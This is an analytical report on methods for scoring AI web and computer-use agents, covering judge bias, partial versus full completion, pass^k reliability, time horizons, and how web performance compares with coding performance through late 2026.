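Rosset and colleagues' later results give a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. With GPT-5 as the agent, WebVoyager's judge passed 90.6% of runs, and the Universal Verifier passed 71.0% of the same runs. On Online-Mind2Web, the Universal Verifier passed 48.6%. So about 20 points of the drop came from the judge, and about 22 from harder tasks and sites less accessible to agents. The judge's share may be overstated, because the Universal Verifier tends to be strict. But *Emergence WebVoyager* also found a lower score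 after standardizing WebVoyager's tasks and judging. It measured Operator at 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported.

Online-Mind2Web fixed the problem of tasks being too easy, but only partly fixed the problem of judging whether agents completed them. WebJudge's scores on the benchmark may still be several points too high or too low, so human labels are worth the cost when the result matters.

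### Partial credit and full completion

An agent can fail a long task on one detail, so OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average credit per task. In the June 2026 paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary accuracy of 20.6%.

Gaps of this size are normal when tasks have many checkpoints. An agent that passed each of 27 independent checkpoints 95% of the time would complete only 25% of tasks. Real checkpoints are not independent, since a mistake at an early one can cause failures at several later ones, but the two scores still measure very different things and can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

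Partial credit can reward an agent that does nothing. In the coding version of the order job, such an agent passed two of the three tests, so it would score 67% if each test counted equally. The tester could avoid this by giving points only for cancelled orders and deducting points for damage.

Partial credit reflects value to the user only on some tasks. An agent that cancels 39 of 40 orders saves the shop's staff a lot of work, but the finance department may return an expense claim with one wrong account code, and the user then has to find the error.

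Rosset and colleagues score an agent's process separately from its outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't put it in the cart because the site requires a login gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. GPT-5 scored 64.9% for process and 48.6% for outcome on Online-Mind2Web. The process score is useful to developers who want to improve the agent, but the outcome score is more useful to customers.

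Published claims often don't make clear which of these measures they use. Simular announced "a 73% success rate on OSWorld 2.0" for its agent, but the chart below that claim labels the figure as a partial score. OpenAI also reports a partial score, labeled as such, of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline subset and August release of the test. Epoch AI charts binary accuracy instead on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. None of these figures can be compared directly.

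Grading can also differ. OpenAI notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. In OSWorld 2.0, models judge about 11.5% of the total score. The original paper used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used qwen3.7-plus as the agent, the judge and the simulated user.

### Step limits, cost and interrupted runs

A tight limit on steps can lower an agent's score a lot. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Extra steps help less once the agent has time to finish or has made a mistake it can't recover from. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on OSWorld 2.0 with 150, 300 and 500 steps. In Gan and colleagues' audit, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps changed GPT-5.5's corrected successes from 58 to 57 in one set-up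 and from 61 to 63 in another.

More steps can also do harm, because an agent may keep acting after it has finished the task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which scores tasks by their subgoals, found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 irrelevant steps after completing every subgoal.

Agents with the same step limit can take very different numbers of actions, because some can send several actions in one step. When Claude Opus 4.8 could do this, it averaged 482 actions in 103 steps per OSWorld 2.0 task. Each task cost about $72, or nearly $8,000 for one pass through all 108. The harness affects cost more than it affects scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses, and the model scored 36.7% for $246 in SeeAct and 40.0% for $1,577 in Browser Use. Costs like these may be one reason most entries on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard come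 from a single run.

Some runs end because the model's provider stops them. OpenAI says that its safety checks on GPT-6 Astra can interrupt legitimate work, which stops a task run through its API. If this happened halfway through the order job, an ordinary verifier would find 20 cancelled orders and score the run zero, as if the agent had given up. Usage limits cause the same problem. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that change while they work, initially mistakenly scored a provider's "session limit" reply as a decision by the model. It now rejects such runs as infrastructure failures. Excluding runs is also risky, because another *EnvOS* filter would have thrown out 25 genuine failures.

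Testers have no common rule for these cases. In one of its health and science tests, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer when Anthropic's safeguards blocked Claude Fable 5.1. It left the Fable models out of three others because they refused most of the questions. For web tasks, the right treatment depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing an agent should count an interrupted run as a failure, because the work did not get done. A researcher measuring what the model can do should exclude interrupted runs and report how many were excluded and why.

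## How reliability is measured over repeated runs

An agent that cancels the right 40 orders today may cancel the wrong ones next week, even with the same model, harness and instruction. A score based on one run per task can't measure this variation. It mostly reflects capability, meaning whether the agent can do a task. A shop that wants to run the job every Monday without supervision also needs reliability, meaning that the agent succeeds every time.

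### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, and capability with pass@k, the chance that at least one does. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1.

A tester estimates these measures by running a task n times and counting c, the number of successes. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs.

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

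pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the order job succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, and k is 2. The eight runs form 28 possible pairs. Only one pair has two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. Fifteen pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. For a whole benchmark, the tester averages these values over all tasks.

A common shortcut, usually called the "plug-in" estimator, is to raise the observed success rate to the power k. Here that gives 0.75², or 0.56, which is slightly too high, and the error can be much larger when k is close to n. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business-workflow tasks 20 times each and used this estimator. The paper reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, but the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

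Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in reliability:

| | Always solves the same 70% of tasks | Has a 70% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@4 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| pass^4 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The first agent is easier to rely on, because its users can learn which jobs to give it. The second is more useful if someone can check each attempt and throw away the failures. That often works for code, where a failed patch does no harm until someone merges it, but not for the order job, where a failed attempt may already have cancelled the wrong orders. *BC-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark for business software, reports pass^5 and omits pass@k because its intended users would not retry repeatedly.

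In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success. They average (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The first agent in the table scores 1 and the second scores 0.16. An agent that always fails also scores 1. They ran 15 models five times per task and found low consistency throughout. Their broader reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, rose moderately over two years on simulated customer service but barely rose on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that includes web browsing.

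That study covered models released up to mid-2026, and some later ones look considerably more consistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, with a pass@1 of 58.3%, but second on reliability, with a pass^20 of 46.9%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

### How errors add up over a long run

In the simplest model of a long task, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step run succeeds 61% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

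In the earlier example, the order job took 167 steps by screen and 4 by code. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the model predicts a success rate of 19% by screen and 96% by code. To succeed 90% of the time by screen, the agent would have to get 99.94% of its steps right.

These figures overstate how much the number of steps can explain. Writing a correct script is harder than clicking a button, so p is unlikely to be the same for both. The errors are also not independent.

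Agents repair some of their errors. If the screen-based agent noticed and fixed 80% of its mistakes, its predicted success rate would rise from 19% to 72%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that long runs fail mainly because agents don't notice their first error, and less because they make errors often.

Second, one error can make others more likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

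Third, some errors recur on every run, so retrying won't help. For example, an agent may always count part-paid orders as unpaid. Other errors may occur only under certain conditions, such as when a page loads slowly.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a related model in which the risk of failure is constant for each minute a person would need for the task, and uses it as a baseline for measuring departures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, also treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It suggests that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

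Agents can handle only much shorter tasks when they must be more reliable. Epoch AI notes that in early 2025, METR's leading time horizon was about an hour at 50% success but 15 minutes at 80%.

### What repeated OSWorld runs showed

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated runs on screen-based tasks. It uses 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. One agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 42% of the tasks.

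In the main experiments, the researchers ran each task three times per setting and compared the settings task by task. They tested whether unreliability came from randomness, ambiguous instructions, or changes in the agent's plan between runs.

To remove randomness, the researchers set three smaller models to temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, and used software designed to make the calculations repeatable. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. In a separate experiment, they changed the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, while the differences in pass^3 for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were not statistically significant.

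The other remedies gave these pass^3 scores:

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

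A model clarified each instruction by rewriting it to mention what the evaluation script would check. This raised pass^3 by 12.2 points for GPT-5, 6.1 for Claude and 2.5 for Kimi. To make behavior steadier, a model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote a plan for later runs to follow. After two rounds, this added another 7.5 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 for Kimi, but lowered Claude's score by 1.1. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks in code and that their method of comparing runs missed some of the effects.

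The study doesn't report what share of unreliability comes from each cause. The effects of the remedies suggest that ambiguous instructions mattered more than varying plans for GPT-5 and Claude, and somewhat less for Kimi. This comparison is rough because the plans also gave the agents new information about the tasks.

Telling the agent what it had done wrong gave the best results for Claude and Kimi. In one task, a user asked for a note on a slide, and Kimi added a comment instead. A simulated user explained that "note" meant speaker notes, and the next attempt succeeded. But a run with retries can include six attempts, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the others. About half of Kimi's gain came from the extra attempts alone.

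Some of what the study calls ambiguity was faulty scoring. One user asked for five addresses, but the scoring script accepted exactly three. The "clarified" instruction asked for three, and the agents went from never succeeding to succeeding every time. Clarification also raised GPT-5's ordinary success rate by 10.5 points, nearly as much as its pass^3, so it made the agent more successful overall without making it much more consistent. Precise instructions are still worth writing, but the study probably overstates how much they would help outside a test.

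### Repeated runs of coding tasks

The closest counterpart for code is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026). They ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 set-ups, using three open models. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Temperature 0 didn't remove the variation here either, partly because rounding and the way servers group requests can change a model's output. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

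The next table sets some of these results beside repeated runs on WebArena from *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

| Test and agent | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, baseline agent | 3 | 54.8% | 65.4% | 43.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

These numbers can't show whether browsing or coding is more repeatable, because the models, tasks and values of k all differ. Repeatability varied widely within coding. Devstral-2's pass^5 was 77% of its ordinary success rate, while DeepSWE-preview's was 45%. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, pass^3 scores were one-half to one-third of pass@3 scores.

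A fairer comparison comes from Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, who gave the same business tasks to web agents and terminal agents running the same models. They had 33 types of task on one platform, with ten versions of each that used different records. This table shows the share of task types in which an agent completed all ten versions:

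| Model | Terminal agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% | 12.1% |

Bechard and colleagues do not claim that either interface is more consistent, which seems right because the two Claude models were more consistent with one interface and the other two models with the other. This measure differs from ordinary pass^k, which repeats an identical task. It may be more relevant to the shop, because the orders are different every Monday.

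### How to run a repeated test

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference between agents that matters. For 500 tasks with typical variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine runs per task to detect a difference of 2 points, and 36 to detect 1 point. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller test sets need more runs per task. With 100 similar tasks, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 45.

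Five runs per task is a reasonable default for a general comparison. That is enough to show which tasks are unstable, but not to detect small differences. Repeats are expensive, especially for web agents. One pass through the tests by Bechard and colleagues cost about $8,650, including $6,115 for the web agents.

Five successful runs of a job are too few to show that an agent does it reliably, because an agent with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed all five times in about 5% of such tests. To show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 successes in a row. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299.

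To compare the reliability of two agents, a tester should give both the same tasks so that differences in difficulty cancel out. McNemar's test suits this comparison. The tester counts the tasks that only agent A solved in every run (b) and those that only agent B did (c), then computes (b − c)² / (b + c). If b is 30 and c is 15, the result is 5.0, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. When b and c add up to less than about 25, the exact version of the test is safer.

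An agent's overall score can stay the same between runs even when many tasks change outcome, because new successes can offset new failures. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a screen-based agent scored 52.5% in both of two identical runs, yet 17.3% of tasks had a different outcome the second time.

McNemar's test does not count partial improvements, such as a task going from one success in five runs to four. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used, can detect them because it compares the number of successes on each task.

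**The difference between the agents should have a 95% interval.** The interval should treat tasks, not individual runs, as the independent units. A simple method is to draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all runs of each task together, and recompute the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *One Success Isn't Reliability* computes the intervals for its success rates this way.

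The standard error of an agent's success rate can vary a lot depending on how it is calculated. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times and succeeded in about 19.5% of runs. The standard error is 1.0 percentage point for repeated runs on the same tasks. The usual formula, which treats all 512 runs as independent, gives 1.75 points. For a new set of similar tasks, the paper's figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, because most tasks either always failed or always succeeded. A claim about how good an agent is in general needs the largest of these standard errors.

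The website needs to be reset before every run. After a successful run of the order job, no qualifying orders remain, so without a reset an agent could pass the next run by doing nothing. Bechard and colleagues restore a fixed snapshot of the platform before each task. They also run the verifier before the agent starts, to confirm that the task doesn't already pass.

For the order job, the snapshot should include stock levels and the email log as well as the orders. The tester also needs to reset the clock, clear the browser's cookies and delete any notes the agent saved. Each simultaneous run needs its own copy of the shop, or the agents will cancel each other's orders.

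A tester can't reset a live website between runs, so repeated tests should use only tasks that change nothing on it. Each run should start with a fresh browser profile. When comparing two agents, the tester should alternate between them so that a redesign or slowdown affects both. Some variation will remain even then. When *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated its live-web tests three times, the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.4 points.

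## How far web performance has trailed coding performance

How far Claude Opus 4.8's computer use trailed its coding in mid-2026 depends on which benchmarks are compared. A table in R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, gives Anthropic's model 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, which would put coding 5 points ahead. The same table gives it 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which would put coding 14 points behind OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0, the model fully completed only 20.6% of tasks, 62 points below its 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

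The model is the same in every case, so these differences come largely from the tests. A score depends on how hard the tasks are, which the test makers choose, so the gap between a coding score and a web score mostly reflects those choices.

### Time horizons as a common scale

METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person would need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, introduced the measure. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time.

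To find it, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the task's length:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here h is the horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and the log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The slope β is the amount the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

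For an 8-minute task and a β of 0.6, an agent with a 2-minute horizon has log-odds of 0.6 × (1 − 3), or −1.2, a 23% chance of success. An agent with a 100-minute horizon has log-odds of 0.6 × (6.64 − 3), or about 2.2, a 90% chance. The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths.

| Time a person needs | 2-minute horizon | 100-minute horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 77% | 99% | 22 points |
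| 2 minutes | 50% | 97% | 47 points |
| 8 minutes | 23% | 90% | 67 points |
| 32 minutes | 8% | 73% | 65 points |
| 128 minutes | 3% | 45% | 42 points |

The difference between the two agents' scores ranges from 22 to 67 points, even though the agents stay the same. The ratio of their horizons is always 50, so it better summarizes how far apart they are.

The 80% horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also charts, is more useful to someone who needs an agent to succeed more than half the time. With β at 0.6, it is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, so 100 minutes becomes 20 minutes and 2 minutes becomes 24 seconds. The early-2025 figures in the previous section differ by a factor of four, with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. By the same formula, a 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon.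 METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A horizon measures task length by how long a person takes, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish faster than people when they succeed. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

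Repeating a task doesn't make it longer by METR's measure either. If a person needs half a minute to cancel an order on a shop's website, cancelling 40 takes 20 minutes, but METR would count this as a half-minute task done 40 times, because each cancellation is independent. The human time also depends on the person's tools. A programmer with access to the shop's API might spend most of the 20 minutes reading documentation, which would be a different kind of task.

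### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, Kwa and Cheng of METR used time horizons to compare AI progress on nine benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), they found that horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. METR put computer use roughly two years behind.

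A 40- to 100-fold difference is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so it is consistent with a two-year lag only if horizons double every 3.6 to 4.5 months. If they double every seven months, the rate METR reported in its original paper for software since 2019, the same difference means a lag of three to four years. The ratio is therefore firmer than the lag, which depends on the doubling rate.

It still rests on weaker data than METR's software horizons. Kwa and Cheng inferred the web horizons from agents' overall scores, without a curve fitted to results on individual tasks, and they had to assume a value for β. How much that assumption matters depends on the score. Epoch AI reported that OSWorld tasks took people a median of about 112 seconds and that the best systems of 2025 scored a little over 40%. If every task took exactly 112 seconds, the formula would give these horizons:

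| OSWorld score | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44 seconds | 70 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 85% | 103 minutes | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |

At an overall score of 40%, the estimated horizon is about a minute whichever slope is right, so the assumed slope made little difference in 2025. The best agents in 2026 score 85%, where the choice of slope changes the estimate 17-fold, so a high overall score on short tasks cannot give a useful horizon.

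The human times are probably a bigger problem. The web times came from demonstrations, and a person recording a demonstration may already know the site and the steps. METR's software times come mostly from contractors who had never seen the task. On METR's own software issues, familiarity made a 5- to 18-fold difference in completion time. If newcomers to the web tasks would need five times as long as the demonstrators, the web horizons would also be five times longer, and the gap would shrink from 40–100 times to 8–20 times. Even an 18-fold correction would leave a gap of 2–6 times. The study is therefore good evidence that web agents were behind in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence of the size of the gap.

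### Scores from 2024 to mid-2026

When OSWorld came out in April 2024, the best model completed 12.2% of its tasks and people completed 72.4%, according to *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026). By mid-2026, several Anthropic models had reached about 85% on the repaired version. The table compares OSWorld scores with those on SWE-bench Verified.

| Period | OSWorld | SWE-bench Verified | Difference |
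|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.2% | 49.0% | 37 points |
| Early 2025 | 32.6% | 62.3% | 30 points |
| Late 2025 | 61.4% | 80.9% | 20 points |
| Mid-2026 | 85.4% | 95.5% | 10 points |

The OSWorld figures for 2025 come from a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, a company that sells browser infrastructure for agents. The first is the score OpenAI reported when it launched Operator. The coding figures up to 2025 come from a CodingFleet timeline. Some of its dates are unreliable, so the table gives only rough periods. The 2026 scores come from R&D World.

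The gap in the last column shrank by almost three-quarters, but coding scores had little room left to rise. In 2024, OSWorld agents failed 1.7 times as often as SWE-bench agents (87.8% of tasks against 51%). In mid-2026, they failed more than three times as often (14.6% against 4.5%). Whether the gap on these two tests narrowed or widened therefore depends on whether one compares successes or failures.

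Horizons are a steadier measure of the speed of progress. With β at 0.6, the rise from 12.2% to 85.4% corresponds to about six doublings of the horizon in a little over two years, or one about every four months. The rise on SWE-bench Verified corresponds to about five doublings in somewhat less time. This fits METR's finding of similar growth rates, though models had seen some SWE-bench solutions in training.

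OSWorld changed during this period. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update affected most of the task instructions and that about 10% changed again afterwards. The 12% and 85% scores therefore come from noticeably different tests. Comparing the 85% with the human score of 72.4% has the same problem, because people were tested on the original tasks.

According to Epoch, a near-perfect OSWorld score would mean that a model can do simple, realistic jobs in popular open-source applications, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. By mid-2026 agents could do most such jobs, whereas in 2024 they failed at seven out of eight.

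Agents also improved at finding information on the web. R&D World lists BrowseComp scores of 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for a team of agents running the same model. That 5.3-point gain from using a team is larger than the 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 when each works alone.

### Longer tasks

Agents did far worse on longer tasks. The June 2026 paper on *OSWorld 2.0* grouped results by how long each task should take a person. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model fully completed more than 10% of tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the models shown fully completed any task over 163 minutes.

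Scores rose quickly after that, though mostly on the partial measure. Steel.dev tracks both measures, and these are the entries that report both:

| System | Partial score | Fully completed | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | OSWorld 2.0's makers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
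| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The table omits the weaker models, and its rows mix two releases of the test. Snorkel AI and Simular both helped make the test. Snorkel's two runs are the easiest to compare because the same team ran both models under the same step limit. Even Fable 5.1, which got the best result with changes to the test, left at least one checkpoint unmet on most tasks.

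OpenAI's September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of measure matters. OpenAI published these scores together:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | Average credit on long desktop and website tasks |
| BrowseComp | 91.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% | Correct short answers to questions that need persistent searching |
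| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 52.6% | Command-line tasks that pass every test |

These scores don't show that Astra is better on the web than at the command line, because BrowseComp involves no transactions and the OSWorld figure includes credit for unfinished work, while Terminal-Bench gives none. With all-or-nothing scoring on both tests, Opus 5 scored higher at the command line, completing 52.6% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's table and 31.4% of OSWorld 2.0 in Snorkel's run. The two tests still differ in difficulty, so this 21-point difference doesn't measure the gap between web and coding performance either.

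Comparing one model with its predecessor is safer, because the test stays the same. Astra gained 20.6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6.9 on OSWorld 2.0, and only 1.1 on BrowseComp, where all three models scored above 90%. It also took less time on OSWorld 2.0, about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The November 2026 models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company's product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, includes these scores:

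| Test | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set, partial score | 89.3% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| WANDR, a search test, relaxed score | 82.1% | 68.7% | 72.3% | not listed |
| FrontierSWE v2, coding | 69.9% | 56.3% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, coding | 49.1% | 32.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld 2.1 is 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI published for OSWorld 2.0 in September. Fable 5.2's 89.3% is almost 17 points above that September score, but about 7 of those points reflect a different version or different settings.

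Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the credit lost fell by about 35% on OSWorld 2.1 and about 43% on the search test, compared with 31% and 25% on the two coding tests. By this measure, web and computer use improved at least as fast as coding, though the comparison covers only one pair of models and two of the scores are lenient.

The better coding model is not always better at web tasks. GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 on both coding tests, by about 10 and 9 points, but trails it by 4 points on OSWorld 2.1. Buyers therefore can't rely on a coding leaderboard to choose the best agent for websites.

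OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in OpenAI's September table, so the new model's score would be about 64.5%. The same article reports a 9-point gain on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line.

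Neither result measures web performance separately. By the OSWorld 2.0 paper's count, only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam list graphical software as the main tool, and agents are also allowed to use a shell or an API. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 overall, but the index averages many skills, so it can't show a gap between two of them.

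### The size of the gap in late 2026

The cross-domain horizon estimates have not kept up with these models. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 figure of 40 to 100 times. METR also began to warn in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

OSWorld 2.0 allows a rough estimate of the horizon for computer use. Its median task takes a person about 96 minutes. If every task took that long and the slope β were 0.6, Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% completion rate would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes, and Fable 5.1's 41.7% would imply about 65 minutes. Varying β from 0.3 to 1.0 would put Fable 5.1's horizon between 44 and 76 minutes. If the leading software horizon was 16 hours or more by then, as METR's warning suggests, it was at least 13 to 22 times as long as Fable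 5.1's horizon on OSWorld 2.0.

That estimate is a guess based on a formula, and it deserves little weight because the method doesn't fit the results by task length. The same method gives Opus 4.7 a horizon of about 17 minutes, which predicts that it would complete almost 40% of half-hour tasks, but it completed at most 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. Completion rates didn't come near 50% for any group of tasks, so any horizon for these models lies below the lengths the test covers well. The OSWorld 2.0 paper concludes that progress on time horizons transfers only partly to this kind of work, because tasks that people find easy are often still hard for agents.

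The best agents of late 2026 succeed most of the time on short, simple computer tasks and on searches for public information, and little of the old gap between web and coding performance remains there. On long tasks that span several sites and applications, they earn most of the credit but have completed fewer than half of the tasks in every result that reports full completion. A gap probably remains on these long tasks, but nobody has measured its size since 2025.

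These scores are also weak evidence of how agents perform on live websites, because OSWorld 2.0 uses copies. They don't separate clicking from coding either. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and using the screen.

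## What happens when the same task is done by screen and by code

Measuring how much the interface matters requires a matched design, in which two agents get the same goal, starting state and verifier, and only the interface differs.

For the order job, the tester would start two identical copies of the shop and give two agents the same instruction. One agent would use the shop's administration site and the other its API. The same program would then compare each database with its starting state. If both agents run the same model, any difference in success rates that is too large to be chance must come from the interface and the harness that provides it.

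However, "code" can mean anything from a list of ready-made commands to a shell in which the agent can write any program. If the shop's command list included "list orders" but not "cancel order", an agent restricted to that list would fail every run, however well it could program.

### The screen against a fixed set of commands

In *GUI vs. CLI* (June 2026), Zhou and colleagues (not the WebArena team) compared graphical and command-line interfaces on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including LibreOffice, Audacity and Chrome. They started with the tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of desktop agents, rewrote the instructions to describe a result instead of a series of clicks, and removed tasks that made sense through only one interface.

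The screen-based agents received screenshots and could use only the mouse and keyboard. They could not open a terminal, even from a menu. The code-based agents had to work through CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop applications as command-line tools. They could inspect files through the shell, but their instructions forbade them to change anything with Python or other general-purpose tools. If no suitable command existed, they had to declare the task infeasible.

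The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent passed every check.

| Model | By screen | By fixed commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

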